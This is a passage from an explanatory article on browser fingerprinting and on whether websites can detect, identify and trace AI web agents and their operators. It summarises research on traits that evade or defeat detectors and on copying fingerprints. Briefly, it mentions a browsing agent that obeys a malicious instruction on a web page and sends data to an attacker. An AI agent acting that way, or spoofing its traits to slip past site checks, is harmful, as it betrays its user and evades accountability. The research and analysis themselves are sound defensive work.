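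However, noise that stays constant for too long becomes an identifier itself. This happened with Canvas Defender, a browser extension with about 21,000 downloads for Chrome in 2018. It picked four random numbers between −10 and 30, one each for red, green, blue and transparency, and added them to every pixel of every canvas until the user clicked a button to change them. The extension inserted a script containing the four numbers into each web page. Vastel (2018) explained how a site could get past the protection, as a warning to users.

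Vastel and colleagues count 40⁴, or 2.56 million, possible sets of numbers. With 21,000 users, the chance that a given user shares her set with anyone else is about 0.8%. (They give this figure as the chance that any two users share a set, but that chance is much higher, because some pair among 21,000 people almost certainly would.) So nearly every user of the extension carried a code that was unique among its users, that any site could read, and that survived the deletion of cookies. Without the extension, she would have had only her ordinary canvas, which similar machines might well have produced too.

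Sites have a reason to look for weaknesses of this kind. Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) studied canvas scripts on popular websites and documented a range of techniques that scripts already use to get around the defences in some modern browsers.

### Noise that a site can ignore

A site may not need to remove the noise if it can recognise the browser from its other traits. Approximate matching makes this possible. Fingerprint Pro still recognised a browser when Luo and colleagues faked its canvas fingerprint. They then tested real privacy tools.

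They visited their own site with each tool switched on, then visited again without cookies to see whether the service returned the same identifier. For the browsers, the second visit was in a separate session. All the tools defeated FingerprintJS, the free library that compares exact hashes. The results for the paid service were different:

| Tool | Same IP address | Through a VPN |
|---|---|---|
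| Firefox, strict tracking setting | recognised | new visitor |
| Brave | recognised | new visitor |
| Extensions that alter or block the canvas | recognised | new visitor |
| Extensions that add noise to fonts, audio or WebGL | recognised | recognised |
| Extensions that fake a different browser or operating system | new visitor, tampering reported | new visitor, tampering reported |
| Firefox, resistFingerprinting | new visitor | new visitor |
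| Tor Browser | new visitor | new visitor |

Tor Browser changes the IP address anyway, so the two columns are not really separate tests for it.

When the researchers faked only the name of the graphics chip in Chrome, the service took the browser for a new visitor. Brave also altered that name, yet the service recognised it. The service's dashboard also reported that the visitor was using "privacy settings" for Brave, but not for resistFingerprinting. Luo and colleagues think it most likely that the service detects Brave and then adapts its matching to what it knows about Brave's noise. If so, users lost some of the protection the noise should have given because their browser was detectable as Brave. Version 1.93 may make recognition harder or easier, because its single generic chip name makes Brave users more alike but no longer changes between sessions.

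Without a familiar IP address to support the match, the service could no longer recognise Brave, Firefox on its strict setting, or browsers with the canvas extensions. It still recognised browsers whose extensions disguised only fonts, audio or WebGL, presumably because those extensions left enough other traits unchanged.

With resistFingerprinting on, the service gave the browser a new identifier. This is a little odd, because a browser that always reports the same standard values ought to get the same identifier on every visit, and perhaps share it with other users of the mode. Luo and colleagues attribute the new identifier to the combination of standard values and the blocked canvas. They did not measure how many users of the same tool would get the same identifier, which matters most for uniformity.

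### When a defence does harm

The tools that failed in these tests were ineffective, but nothing in the results suggests that they made browsers easier to recognise. Fingerprint Pro would also recognise an unprotected copy of Chrome that came back from the same address with the same traits. Someone who switched from Chrome to Brave would have gained little protection at home and a good deal on a VPN.

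Vastel and colleagues argue that tools for faking the user-agent string do not always make browsers easier to track just because they are detectable, contrary to what earlier researchers had claimed. They think it depends on whether a site can tell which tool it is, how many people use it, whether the site can recover the true values, and how much information the tool leaks.

*FP-Scanner* could detect both Brave and Firefox's fingerprinting protection. But each had millions of users and hid several distinctive traits, so Vastel and colleagues judged that a site lost more identifying information from the hidden traits than it gained by detecting the tool.

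Random Agent Spoofer, a Firefox extension with 160,000 downloads, did worse. It switched between complete profiles taken from real browsers, so its false values were consistent with one another, but a site could still detect the extension and work out the real browser and operating system. By default, the extension also left the canvas unchanged. Few of its users are likely to have had the same canvas, so a site could have identified many of them by combining the canvas with the extension's presence and the real browser and operating system.

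Randomisation therefore makes a browser easier to identify when the tool is detectable, has few users, and either leaves distinctive traits unprotected or adds a lasting mark of its own. Canvas Defender met all these conditions, and Brave does not. Vastel and colleagues advise people to choose a tool with many users, even if it changes few traits. They advise developers to block a trait or give everyone the same value for it, because a site may be able to infer the true value from one with added noise.

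Princeton CITP's *Against privacy defeatism* argues that people misread an early landmark study of fingerprinting as proof that defence was hopeless, which discouraged browser makers from trying. resistFingerprinting, a mode built into an ordinary browser, defeated a leading commercial fingerprinting service even without a VPN, which supports the more hopeful view. But most people don't use that mode, and the noise that Brave and Firefox's strict setting added did not stop the service from recognising a browser at its usual IP address.

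## Can a site tell which agent or which model is visiting?

The airline could ask what kind of software visited last night instead of who the visitor was. Three experiments from 2026 tested how well a site can determine this. In each one, researchers sent known agents to web pages and recorded what the pages could observe. They trained a classifier on most of the sessions, labeled with their sources, and then tested whether it could identify the source of the rest. The classifier's task was to identify the agent product in two of the experiments and the language model inside the agent in the third.

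All three report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For a given agent, precision is the share of sessions labelled with its name that really came from it, and recall is the share of its own sessions that got the label. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent makes 100 visits. A classifier labels 90 of them correctly but also attributes 60 visits by others to the agent. Recall is 90/100, or 0.9, precision is 90/150, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.72. An F1 of 1 means no missed visits and no false alarms. When a classifier has many possible labels, researchers usually report the average of the F1 scores for each label.

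### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and tested seven agents on it. Five worked in a browser on the lab's computers: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. The other two, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, ran in the cloud. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, divided equally among the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

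The site recorded 418 measures of the browser and 50 of behaviour. The researchers trained separate classifiers on each kind and on both together, using 80% of the sessions for training and 20% for testing:

| Traits used | F1, agents only | F1, agents and students |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The browser scores are lower because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had the same fingerprint on the lab's MacBook. The researchers ran every Atlas session on that laptop but spread the other two agents over several computers. The classifier learned to label the shared fingerprint "Atlas", so it mislabelled Claude and Browser Use whenever they ran on the MacBook.

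For most local agents, the number of fingerprints roughly matched the number of computers the researchers ran them on, so the fingerprints mainly described the lab's machines. Comet stood out on the Mac only because its text measurements were larger, and on Windows because it reported a font that Claude and Browser Use didn't.

Unlike the other agents, Skyvern replaced some of the real values with its own. It reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels and New York time, while the other agents on the same Mac reported a smaller screen and Los Angeles time. It gave the same false values on Linux. If these are Skyvern's default settings, a site could recognise them on any owner's machine.

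The cloud agents' fingerprints were also distinctive. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, while the operating system it reported switched between Linux and macOS. Manus reported 6 cores, no fonts and an unusual screen size. Over about 1,000 visits each, ChatGPT Agent produced only seven different fingerprints and Manus five. Other customers' agents would presumably show the same values.

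No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, because the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may still share fingerprints in practice. The score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well browser traits would separate people from local agents on a real site.

### How the agents typed, scrolled and clicked

Behaviour separated the agents much better, largely because each harness has its own way of entering text. The table gives average times in milliseconds:

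| Visitor | How it entered text | Gap between keys | Time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | pasted it with a programmed command | – | – |
| Comet | pasted it with a programmed command | – | 3 |
| ChatGPT Agent | pasted it with Ctrl+V | – | 67 |
| Claude for Chrome | filled the field directly, or typed if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manus | typed | 1 | 53 |
| Browser Use | typed | 5 | 10 |
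| Skyvern | filled in long text directly, then typed the last 20 characters | 10 | 11 |
| Students | typed | 120 | 97 |

The students also typed much less regularly. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 for every agent that typed. People often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Corrections, however, were a poor sign of a human. Skyvern sometimes typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version with the same meaning, perhaps because the model had produced several wordings.

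Some agents behaved in ways that didn't match their browser fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent pressed Ctrl+V to paste even in sessions where its browser reported a Mac, which uses Cmd+V.

Wang and colleagues compared the measurements with the code of the two open-source agents. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keys, very close to what the site measured. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the site measured a gap of about 5 milliseconds and a hold of about 10, probably because the browser queued the keystrokes and processed them in bursts. Browser Use also empties each field before filling it, so in the booking form it triggered about twice as many change events (signals that a field's content has changed) as the other agents.

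The operator's instructions can also affect these traits. In the forum task, every agent had instructions to type its reply instead of pasting it. Only Claude changed its method, from filling the field directly to pressing keys.

Agents also scrolled in jumps, whereas people scrolled continuously. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that their models receive the page's underlying structure, including where everything is. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in a series of shorter bursts, as expected if a model works from screenshots and needs a new one after each move. Browser Use did some of both.

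A student's pointer passed through a series of recorded positions as it curved towards a button, while an agent's pointer produced a single movement event at the button, followed immediately by a click. The shape of the pointer's path was the classifier's second most useful measure, after whether the visitor had pasted anything.

Another experiment suggests that these signs come from the software rather than the model's thinking. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation library. The signal they found came from Playwright, which doesn't generate the stream of pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse produces, rather than from the rhythm of pauses for thought and bursts of action they had expected. They tested only one model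 with one harness, and their human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, so the people and the agent were doing different tasks.

### New tasks and real traffic

Wang and colleagues' near-perfect scores are for tasks that the classifier had already seen. To find out how it would cope with a new one, they trained it on two of their tasks and tested it on the third:

| New task | F1, behaviour alone | F1, behaviour and browser |
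|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shop | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Behaviour alone did worst on the booking form, whose date pickers, drop-down menus and switches call for different actions. The scores that combined behaviour with browser traits stayed high because those traits don't depend on the task.

However, the lab used the same computers throughout, so their fingerprints were already in the classifier's training data. An agent on a stranger's laptop would have an unfamiliar screen size and set of fonts. Wang and colleagues tested new tasks but not new computers, and the combined scores could be much lower on both.

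The airline would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes a customer for an agent. The test set had about 109 human sessions, and the combined classifier got all of them right. With no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or nearly 3% here. If 100 of the airline's 10,000 daily visitors were agents, a 3% error rate would flag 297 of the 9,900 people. Even if the classifier caught every agent, about three in four flagged visitors would be people.

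The real error rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it. The 109 sessions also weren't fully independent, because they came from at most 56 students at one university, and each student did the tasks several times.

The classifier's accuracy also took time to level off, about one minute with both kinds of trait and about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished the whole task within three minutes, so the airline might not identify an agent until it had already held a seat. The classifier can choose from only eight labels, one for each agent in the study and one for humans, so it would give one of those labels to an agent from outside the study too.

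Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with the free service of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites against bots. They turned on both of its controls for AI bots and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which is on its list of bots that have identified themselves. It also stopped some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, and the local browsers continued the task. It stopped some requests from ChatGPT-User too, but ChatGPT Agent still finished.

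The researchers' classifier detected all seven, but it had a large advantage because they had trained it on the same seven agents and the same site. The comparison also didn't include Cloudflare's paid service. Still, the comparison suggests that sites that rely on agents to identify themselves will miss most of them.

### What the connection shows about the host

Kang and colleagues also used evidence from the network connection. Their program, MARK, recorded six agents, 30 times each, on seven test pages. Three were the open-source systems AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. The others were the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which control a browser with a mouse and keyboard as a person would. The researchers also recorded 30 people and three traditional crawlers, which collect pages by following links.

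They repeatedly trained a classifier on 29 of the 30 runs of each agent and tested it on the one they had left out. Behaviour alone identified every agent correctly, as did all the traits together. The network traits were much less even:

| Visitor | F1, timing of requests | F1, TLS and HTTP/2 settings | F1, headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
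| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The zeros mean that the classifier attributed every Gemini run to another visitor, whether it used connection settings or headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical values for both.

The agents differed most clearly in the order of their ciphers, the encryption methods that a browser lists in order of preference when it connects. Two of the main ciphers are AES and ChaCha20. AES is very fast on the many processors that have built-in instructions for it, but ChaCha20 is usually faster on processors without them. Chromium, on which all the browsers in the test are based, checks whether the machine has hardware support for AES and orders the list accordingly.

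Browser Use and Skyvern list AES first in at least 99% of their connections, while the other four agents list ChaCha20 first in at least 93% of theirs. Kang and colleagues conclude that the difference probably reflects where each agent was running, such as the type of processor or virtual machine, and not the agent itself. If someone moved Browser Use to a server without AES support, it would presumably list ChaCha20 first too. The airline can learn at most one fact about the visitor's hardware from the cipher order, and a great many machines share it.

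Some of the headers are more specific to the agent. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers describing the request's purpose formed a combination that no ordinary browser would send. One example is a request for an image embedded in a page, with a header indicating that the request didn't come from a page. AutoGen's user-agent string usually named Microsoft Edge, while another header named headless Chrome (Chrome running without a visible window). Mistakes like these probably come from the harness, so they would also appear when it ran on another machine, until its developers corrected them.

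The browser writes an agent's headers, and the model normally doesn't control their order. Yet Kang and colleagues report that the headers were in a new order nearly every time an agent opened a page, and they attribute this to the agent's reasoning. A fault in the logging seems more likely.

Kang and colleagues suggest that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT look similar because they may share infrastructure, which would be surprising for competing companies. The test setup could have caused the similarity instead. Anthropic and Google offer computer use as a service to developers, where the model chooses the actions and the developer supplies the browser. If the researchers ran these agents in the same version of headless Chrome on similar machines, their connections would look alike.

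Network traits can sometimes help tell agents apart. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports distinguishing six web agents by their network, header and browser traits, without using their behaviour.

### A perfect score on seven pages

MARK's score of 100% depends a good deal on how the test was designed. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use the research team's laptop. The high scores for people in the two network columns therefore mostly show that the classifier could recognise that laptop. The behavioural result is sounder because the behaviour came from 30 different people.

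Because their classifier might have been recognising machines, the researchers ran it again without many of the traits that could reveal the source. The average F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for connection settings and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers. The combined score stayed at 1.00, as was likely, since behaviour alone already gave a perfect score. Cipher order also isn't on the list of removed traits.

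Some of the behaviour was specific to the test pages. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel. Since the classifier's data included which pages a session had visited, it could separate these two agents from the other four without using any typing or movement data. The airline's site has no such pages. Kang and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not test their classifier on a new task.

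Thirty runs is also a small sample. By the same rule as before, the error rate for that agent could be as high as about 10%, even with 30 correct answers out of 30.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test later versions of the agents. The two studies suggest that differences between versions could matter a lot. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, but the ChatGPT agent that Kang and colleagues tested typed character by character. Skyvern typed up to 20 characters of each text in the first study and almost none in the second.

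Both studies could be right, since OpenAI's product had changed and the researchers may have used different versions of Skyvern. But a site that identified ChatGPT by its pasting in the spring would probably have missed it in the autumn using the same test.

### Identifying the model

In both studies, each product came with its own harness, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between two products came from their models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness fixed and changed the model. The harness, Midscene.js, shows the model only screenshots. Each of 14 models got the same 1,050 tasks, of which 600 involved answering a question by browsing Wikipedia and 450 involved finding a product on Amazon.

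A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average time between clicks and how widely the clicks spread over the screen. They used no headers, network addresses or browser traits.

The paper's abstract says that this identifies the model "with up to 96% F1". That is the score of one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. With the same type of classifier, most models did worse:

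| Model | Wikipedia, first set | Wikipedia, second set | Amazon, first set | Amazon, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The overall average is about 0.75. Guessing among 14 models would give about 0.07, so the models clearly leave traces in their actions. But for a typical model, the classifier makes far more mistakes than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

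The strongest traces were in the timing, including how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The classifier may therefore have been recognising the computers running the models. To check, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three of the models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on sessions from one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on sessions from the other. Without timing data, it still scored 0.70 to 0.73.

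The actions themselves carry some of the information, and when the researchers retrained a classifier on artificially delayed sessions, it did nearly as well as before. However, the researchers did not vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers. A provider that moved a model to faster hardware might change its timing without changing the model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found no relation between a model's ability and how easily the classifier identified it, which suggests that the classifier is not simply separating slow, confused models from efficient ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of Wikipedia questions correctly, and the classifier identified it with an F1 of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating screens, answered only 3% correctly but was easier to identify, with an F1 of 0.90.

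Short visits gave much weaker results. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The classifier also scored lower with more candidate models. On the first set of Wikipedia questions, it scored 0.97 with two candidates and 0.78 with all 14.

### When the harness or the site changes

To find out what happens with a different harness, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models again in Browser Use, which gives the model text from the page as well as screenshots. They did this for one set of Wikipedia questions and one set of Amazon tasks:

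| Sessions used for training | Sessions used for testing | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| one harness | same harness | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| one harness | the other harness | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| both harnesses | either harness | 0.74 to 0.81 |

Guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained to recognise Claude in one harness did no better than chance at recognising it in the other. The harness determines what input the model receives and which actions are available, and the model chooses among those actions, so a site observes the combined effect of both.

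Training the classifier on both harnesses restored most of its accuracy, but it had then seen every model in both, and the researchers didn't test it on a third. It could well fail to identify a model running in a harness that someone wrote themselves. For well-known harnesses, a site could perhaps identify the harness with a classifier like Wang and colleagues', then identify the model with another classifier trained on that harness. None of the three studies tested this.

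The classifiers did not transfer well between tasks either. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.41 to 0.50 on the other set, and the same test with two sets of Amazon tasks gave 0.53 to 0.56. Training on both sets from the same site raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.81. Classifiers trained on one site and tested on the other scored 0.26 and 0.30.

The airline would therefore have to send agents to its own pages and record them. That is probably affordable. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their main data in about three days and paid $2,890 for the models they accessed online. Training the classifier on the recordings then took about three seconds. The airline would have to repeat this whenever an important model or harness came out.

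### Models the classifier has never seen

A new model might visit before the airline has recorded it. Ideally the classifier would then label the visitor as unknown. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time, training the classifier on the other 13, and checking whether it rated sessions from the missing model as less familiar than sessions from the others.

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen session from the unknown model looks less familiar than one from a known model. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.84 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

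Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to identify when the classifier had trained on it. When the classifier had not, Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, and only 0.38 on one. Scores this low mean that its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of models in the training data. A site that relied on this method would often mistake such a new model for one it had already recorded.

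### Two customers of the same product

The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues address the airline's first two questions, whether the visitor is an agent and which product it is. Their answers are good for the agents and pages they tested, but much less certain for new tasks, computers and versions. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume the site already knows the visitor is an agent and try to identify which model it uses, with moderate success when the harness and the site are familiar.

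None of the three studies tested whether a site can recognize a returning agent or identify who is responsible for it. In each study, one research team ran all the agents, so the classifiers were never tested on two operators of the same product. They would not be well suited to telling such operators apart anyway. The researchers trained them to give every Comet session the same label, for example, which means ignoring the differences between Comet sessions, and only those differences could contain a trace of the operator.

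Knowing which product is visiting provides only a small part of the information needed to identify its user. Picking one of seven equally common products gives the airline 2.8 bits. ChatGPT has about 50 million paying users, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite, and singling out one of them would take another 25.6 bits.

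## Can a fingerprint lead to the operator?

Even if the airline knows that its nightly visitor is a web agent, has a fair idea which product it is, and has linked thirty nights of visits, it still doesn't know who operates the agent, so it can't bill them.

Herbert Lin notes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that attribution can mean finding a machine, the person at its keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. Which of these is needed depends on the purpose. The airline only has to recognise the machine to block the visitor, but it has to identify the responsible party to send a bill. If the visitor was an agent, there may have been nobody at the keyboard.

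### From a click to a name

The airline has to make four inferences to get from the held seats to an operator. "Environment" here means a browser and the machine it runs on.

| Inference | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| These actions belong to one session | Cookies, request logs, timing | The site |
| These sessions came from one environment | Browser fingerprint, cookies, network address | The site |
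| This environment was working for one account | Records of which customer was using which machine, connection or model at the time | The agent provider, hosting company, internet provider or model developer |
| This account belongs to a particular person or firm | Payment details, contracts, identity checks | The company that runs the account, and its payment firm |

A fingerprint helps link sessions and identify the environment they ran in, but it doesn't help identify the operator's account or name unless the operator once logged in to the airline's site from the same environment.

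With an agent, even sorting actions into sessions can go wrong. Kang and colleagues found that 13% of Skyvern's connections sent certain request fields in an order that none of the other agents used, which suggests that a separate program was making some of the requests without going through the browser. A site could mistake one agent for two visitors. One task can also start several agents and sessions at once, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?*

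The step from the environment to an account is usually the hardest for the airline, because the evidence is split between the airline and the company that hosts the language model. The airline has the clicks, the network address and the fingerprint. The host has a log of the calls to the model and the account that made them, but it doesn't see what the agent then did on the airline's site. Chocron and colleagues conclude that neither side can connect the agent to an account on its own. The provider of a cloud agent is better placed to do so because it also runs the browser.

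Logs can also fail to identify the right account. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses an outside add-on to call a service. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. If the two agents belong to different customers, an investigator relying on that log would identify the wrong one.

Finding the account's owner does not always identify the person responsible, either. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that legal accountability needs a reliable path from an action to a definite legal person, but that this may be a straw person rather than the one actually responsible. The paper describes a national system in China that deliberately divides the knowledge needed to trace an agent's owner. One government body can connect the agent to a pseudonym,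 another can connect the pseudonym to a person, and neither can do both.

Errors accumulate across the four inferences. If each has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Cloud, local and self-hosted agents

Thousands of cloud browsers may start from the same machine image, a template for the operating system, fonts and settings. Their shared fingerprint then identifies the provider at best. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 96.6% of Manus's runs had the same fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent varied more, but 64.3% of its runs still shared one fingerprint.

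This variation is of little use for finding a customer. Based on the distributions Wang and colleagues report, knowing which of its fingerprints an agent used gives an average of about 1.4 bits of information for ChatGPT Agent and 0.3 for Manus. That information doesn't describe the customer, since one research team produced all seven of ChatGPT Agent's fingerprints, probably because OpenAI was changing the product during the tests. A customer's fingerprint can therefore change over time, and unrelated customers can share one.

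A local agent works in its owner's browser, so if the owner ever used that browser to buy a ticket from the airline, the airline may already have a name to match the fingerprint. But several people in a household or an office may use the same browser. Even if only one person does, the fingerprint doesn't show whether the owner or the agent was clicking, and a person can take over from an agent halfway through a booking.

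For the seat holds, this may not matter much, since an owner who starts an agent is its operator. It matters more if the agent did something its owner never asked for. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. They treat the owner's account as still responsible for the session, but the attacker as the immediate cause of the harm. The fingerprint would look the same if the owner had sent the data on purpose.

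Fingerprinting works best on a self-hosted agent, whose operator installs the harness and the browser on a machine they own or rent. Suppose someone runs Browser Use on a rented server, with an old version of Chromium, Polish as the preferred language and an odd window size. Few other visitors will share that combination. It may also last for months, because the server's display setup stays the same and its software changes only when the operator updates it. These traits therefore stay the same from one of the operator's visits to the next, unlike the variation among cloud browsers. The hosting company can look up which customer was renting the server's IP address.

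Tracing an operator by fingerprint depends on the operator having their own setup. Operators who keep Skyvern's default screen size and time zone may have very similar fingerprints. An operator who self-hosts can also change every trait. If the model runs on the operator's hardware too, no model provider has a log of its calls, so Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method.

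### Forty other browsers

Even a rare fingerprint can match a lot of innocent people. Take one that a single browser in 50,000 shares, and suppose that two million browsers could have made the visit. On average, about 40 of the innocent ones will match as well as the real one does. If the airline has no other evidence, each of these 41 browsers is equally likely to be the source:

chance that a match is right = 1 / (1 + N × p)

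Here N is the number of other candidates and p is the share of them that match by coincidence. If N × p is 40, a given match is correct about 2% of the time.

"One in 50,000" is the chance that a given innocent browser would match, so a check of two million browsers would turn up about 40 innocent matches. The figure is easily misread as the chance that a matching browser is innocent.

A second clue can change the result completely. Suppose the airline also knows something about the visitor that is true of one candidate in 1,000, and that has nothing to do with the fingerprint. The expected number of innocent browsers that match on both counts is

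2,000,000 × 1/50,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.04

and the chance that a match is right is now 1/1.04, or about 96%.

Both figures assume that the operator is one of the two million candidates. That may be false if the candidates are the airline's own customers, because the visitor may never have bought a ticket. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the operator was on the list, and the airline ran many such searches, each would produce an average of 0.1 correct matches and 0.04 wrong ones, so only about 71% of the matches would be right. A match can therefore be much less certain than the two figures imply when an investigator searches whatever records are available.

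### Clues from the same machine

Clues from a cloud agent's browser usually share a source, so their frequencies can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Manus's browser reported a screen of 1280 by 1100 pixels, UTC time and no installed fonts. Suppose that across the web, one browser in 50,000 has that screen size, and one in 1,000 combines UTC time with an empty font list. Multiplying the two gives one in 50 million, and the airline might wrongly conclude that it had found its customer.

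But the screen size, clock and fonts all come from the machine that Manus runs on. If the other 40 matches on screen size are also Manus customers, nearly all of them will have the same clock and fonts. Judging by the share of runs with Manus's most common fingerprint, the second clue would eliminate one or two of the 40. The chance that a given match is right would rise from 2.4% to 2.5%, instead of to 96%.

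Adding network traits doesn't help identify the operator, because the cipher order probably reflects the host's hardware and the network address belongs to the provider or its host. An airline that collected 50 traits from a hosted browser could find that they all describe the same machine image.

Useful extra evidence has to come from the operator's behavior. For example, the visitor may always hold seats on the same two routes or enter passenger names from an earlier booking. These clues also need careful interpretation, since many people have good reason to watch a busy route. But unlike the provider's fonts, they vary from one customer to the next.

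Clues overlap less for local and self-hosted agents, though a home network address in Berlin and a German time zone still provide largely the same information.

### Copied fingerprints

The wrong matches described so far are accidental, but an operator can also deliberately make a browser present someone else's fingerprint, as with the stolen profiles sold on Genesis Market.

*Gummy Browsers* (2021) tested such impersonation against leading recognition methods of the time. An attacker who collected a fingerprint during one visit to the attacker's site could pass as the victim's browser more than 90% of the time over a long period. The methods still recognised the real victim, so neither the victim nor the site would have noticed anything unusual.

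Some companies outside the laboratory also appear to act on whichever fingerprint they receive. In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024) used code from *Gummy Browsers* to study online advertising. They gave automated browsers a browsing history on a particular subject, changed the fingerprints of some, and compared the auctions for advertising space. When the fingerprints changed, advertisers' bids changed and the number of data-sharing requests fell. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see how any company made its decisions, but it suggests that some companies were using the fingerprint to recognise a person.

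Login systems provide a more direct test, because the site has stored a fingerprint with a customer's name. Many services ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, only when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), Lin, Ilia and colleagues checked whether a different device with the right password and a copied fingerprint would count as familiar. It did at 10 of the 16 services they tested, including a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency exchange. The copies failed only at some of the services that also required a network address the customer had used before. They concluded that services should combine fingerprints with other signals, such as the network address or a particular cookie.

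Criminals have been collecting the fingerprints they need for this. *Rods with Laser Beams* (Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues, 2023) studied phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The share of these pages that used fingerprinting rose steadily during the study, doubling from the first month to the last.

Sites can detect some of the imitations. Kalantari and colleagues examined 11 versions of the browsers that criminals use to load stolen profiles, and nine had traits that didn't match the browser they were imitating. The other two changed their engine along with the name, which makes them much harder to catch. The researchers ran their detector at a large financial company for four and a half months, and it flagged 897 of about 205,000 sessions. An account takeover followed 2% of the flagged sessions within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions.

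A flagged session was nearly five times as likely as an average one to come before a takeover, so the flag is useful. But 98% of flagged sessions were not followed by a takeover in that time, and the 18 or so that were made up a small part of the roughly 880 takeovers overall. A company can reasonably respond to such a flag by asking for another proof of identity, but the flag would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

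Impersonation is a worse problem than chance matches. When a match is a coincidence, another clue will usually rule out the innocent person. But an imitator who has copied an entire profile also matches on screen, language and time zone, so checking more browser traits only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The trail then leads to an innocent person whose computer does have that fingerprint. If one harmful visit in 20 uses a copied profile, no number of matching traits can make the airline more than 95% sure that it has the right browser.

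Someone could also imitate a product by giving a self-hosted browser the screen size, clock and fonts of a well-known cloud agent. A site owner who relied on those values would wrongly blame the provider, which may be able to clear itself by showing that none of its browsers visited the site at the time.

An attacker who can use the victim's machine may not need to copy anything. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) argued against redesigning the internet so that every packet of data could be traced to a person, because the most serious attacks on the United States came from other jurisdictions and in several stages. An attacker who breaks into one computer and uses it to reach the next leaves a trail to the first computer's owner. An agent working through a hijacked browser would likewise have a genuine fingerprint, so the airline would write to the browser's owner instead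 of the agent's operator.

### Asking the provider

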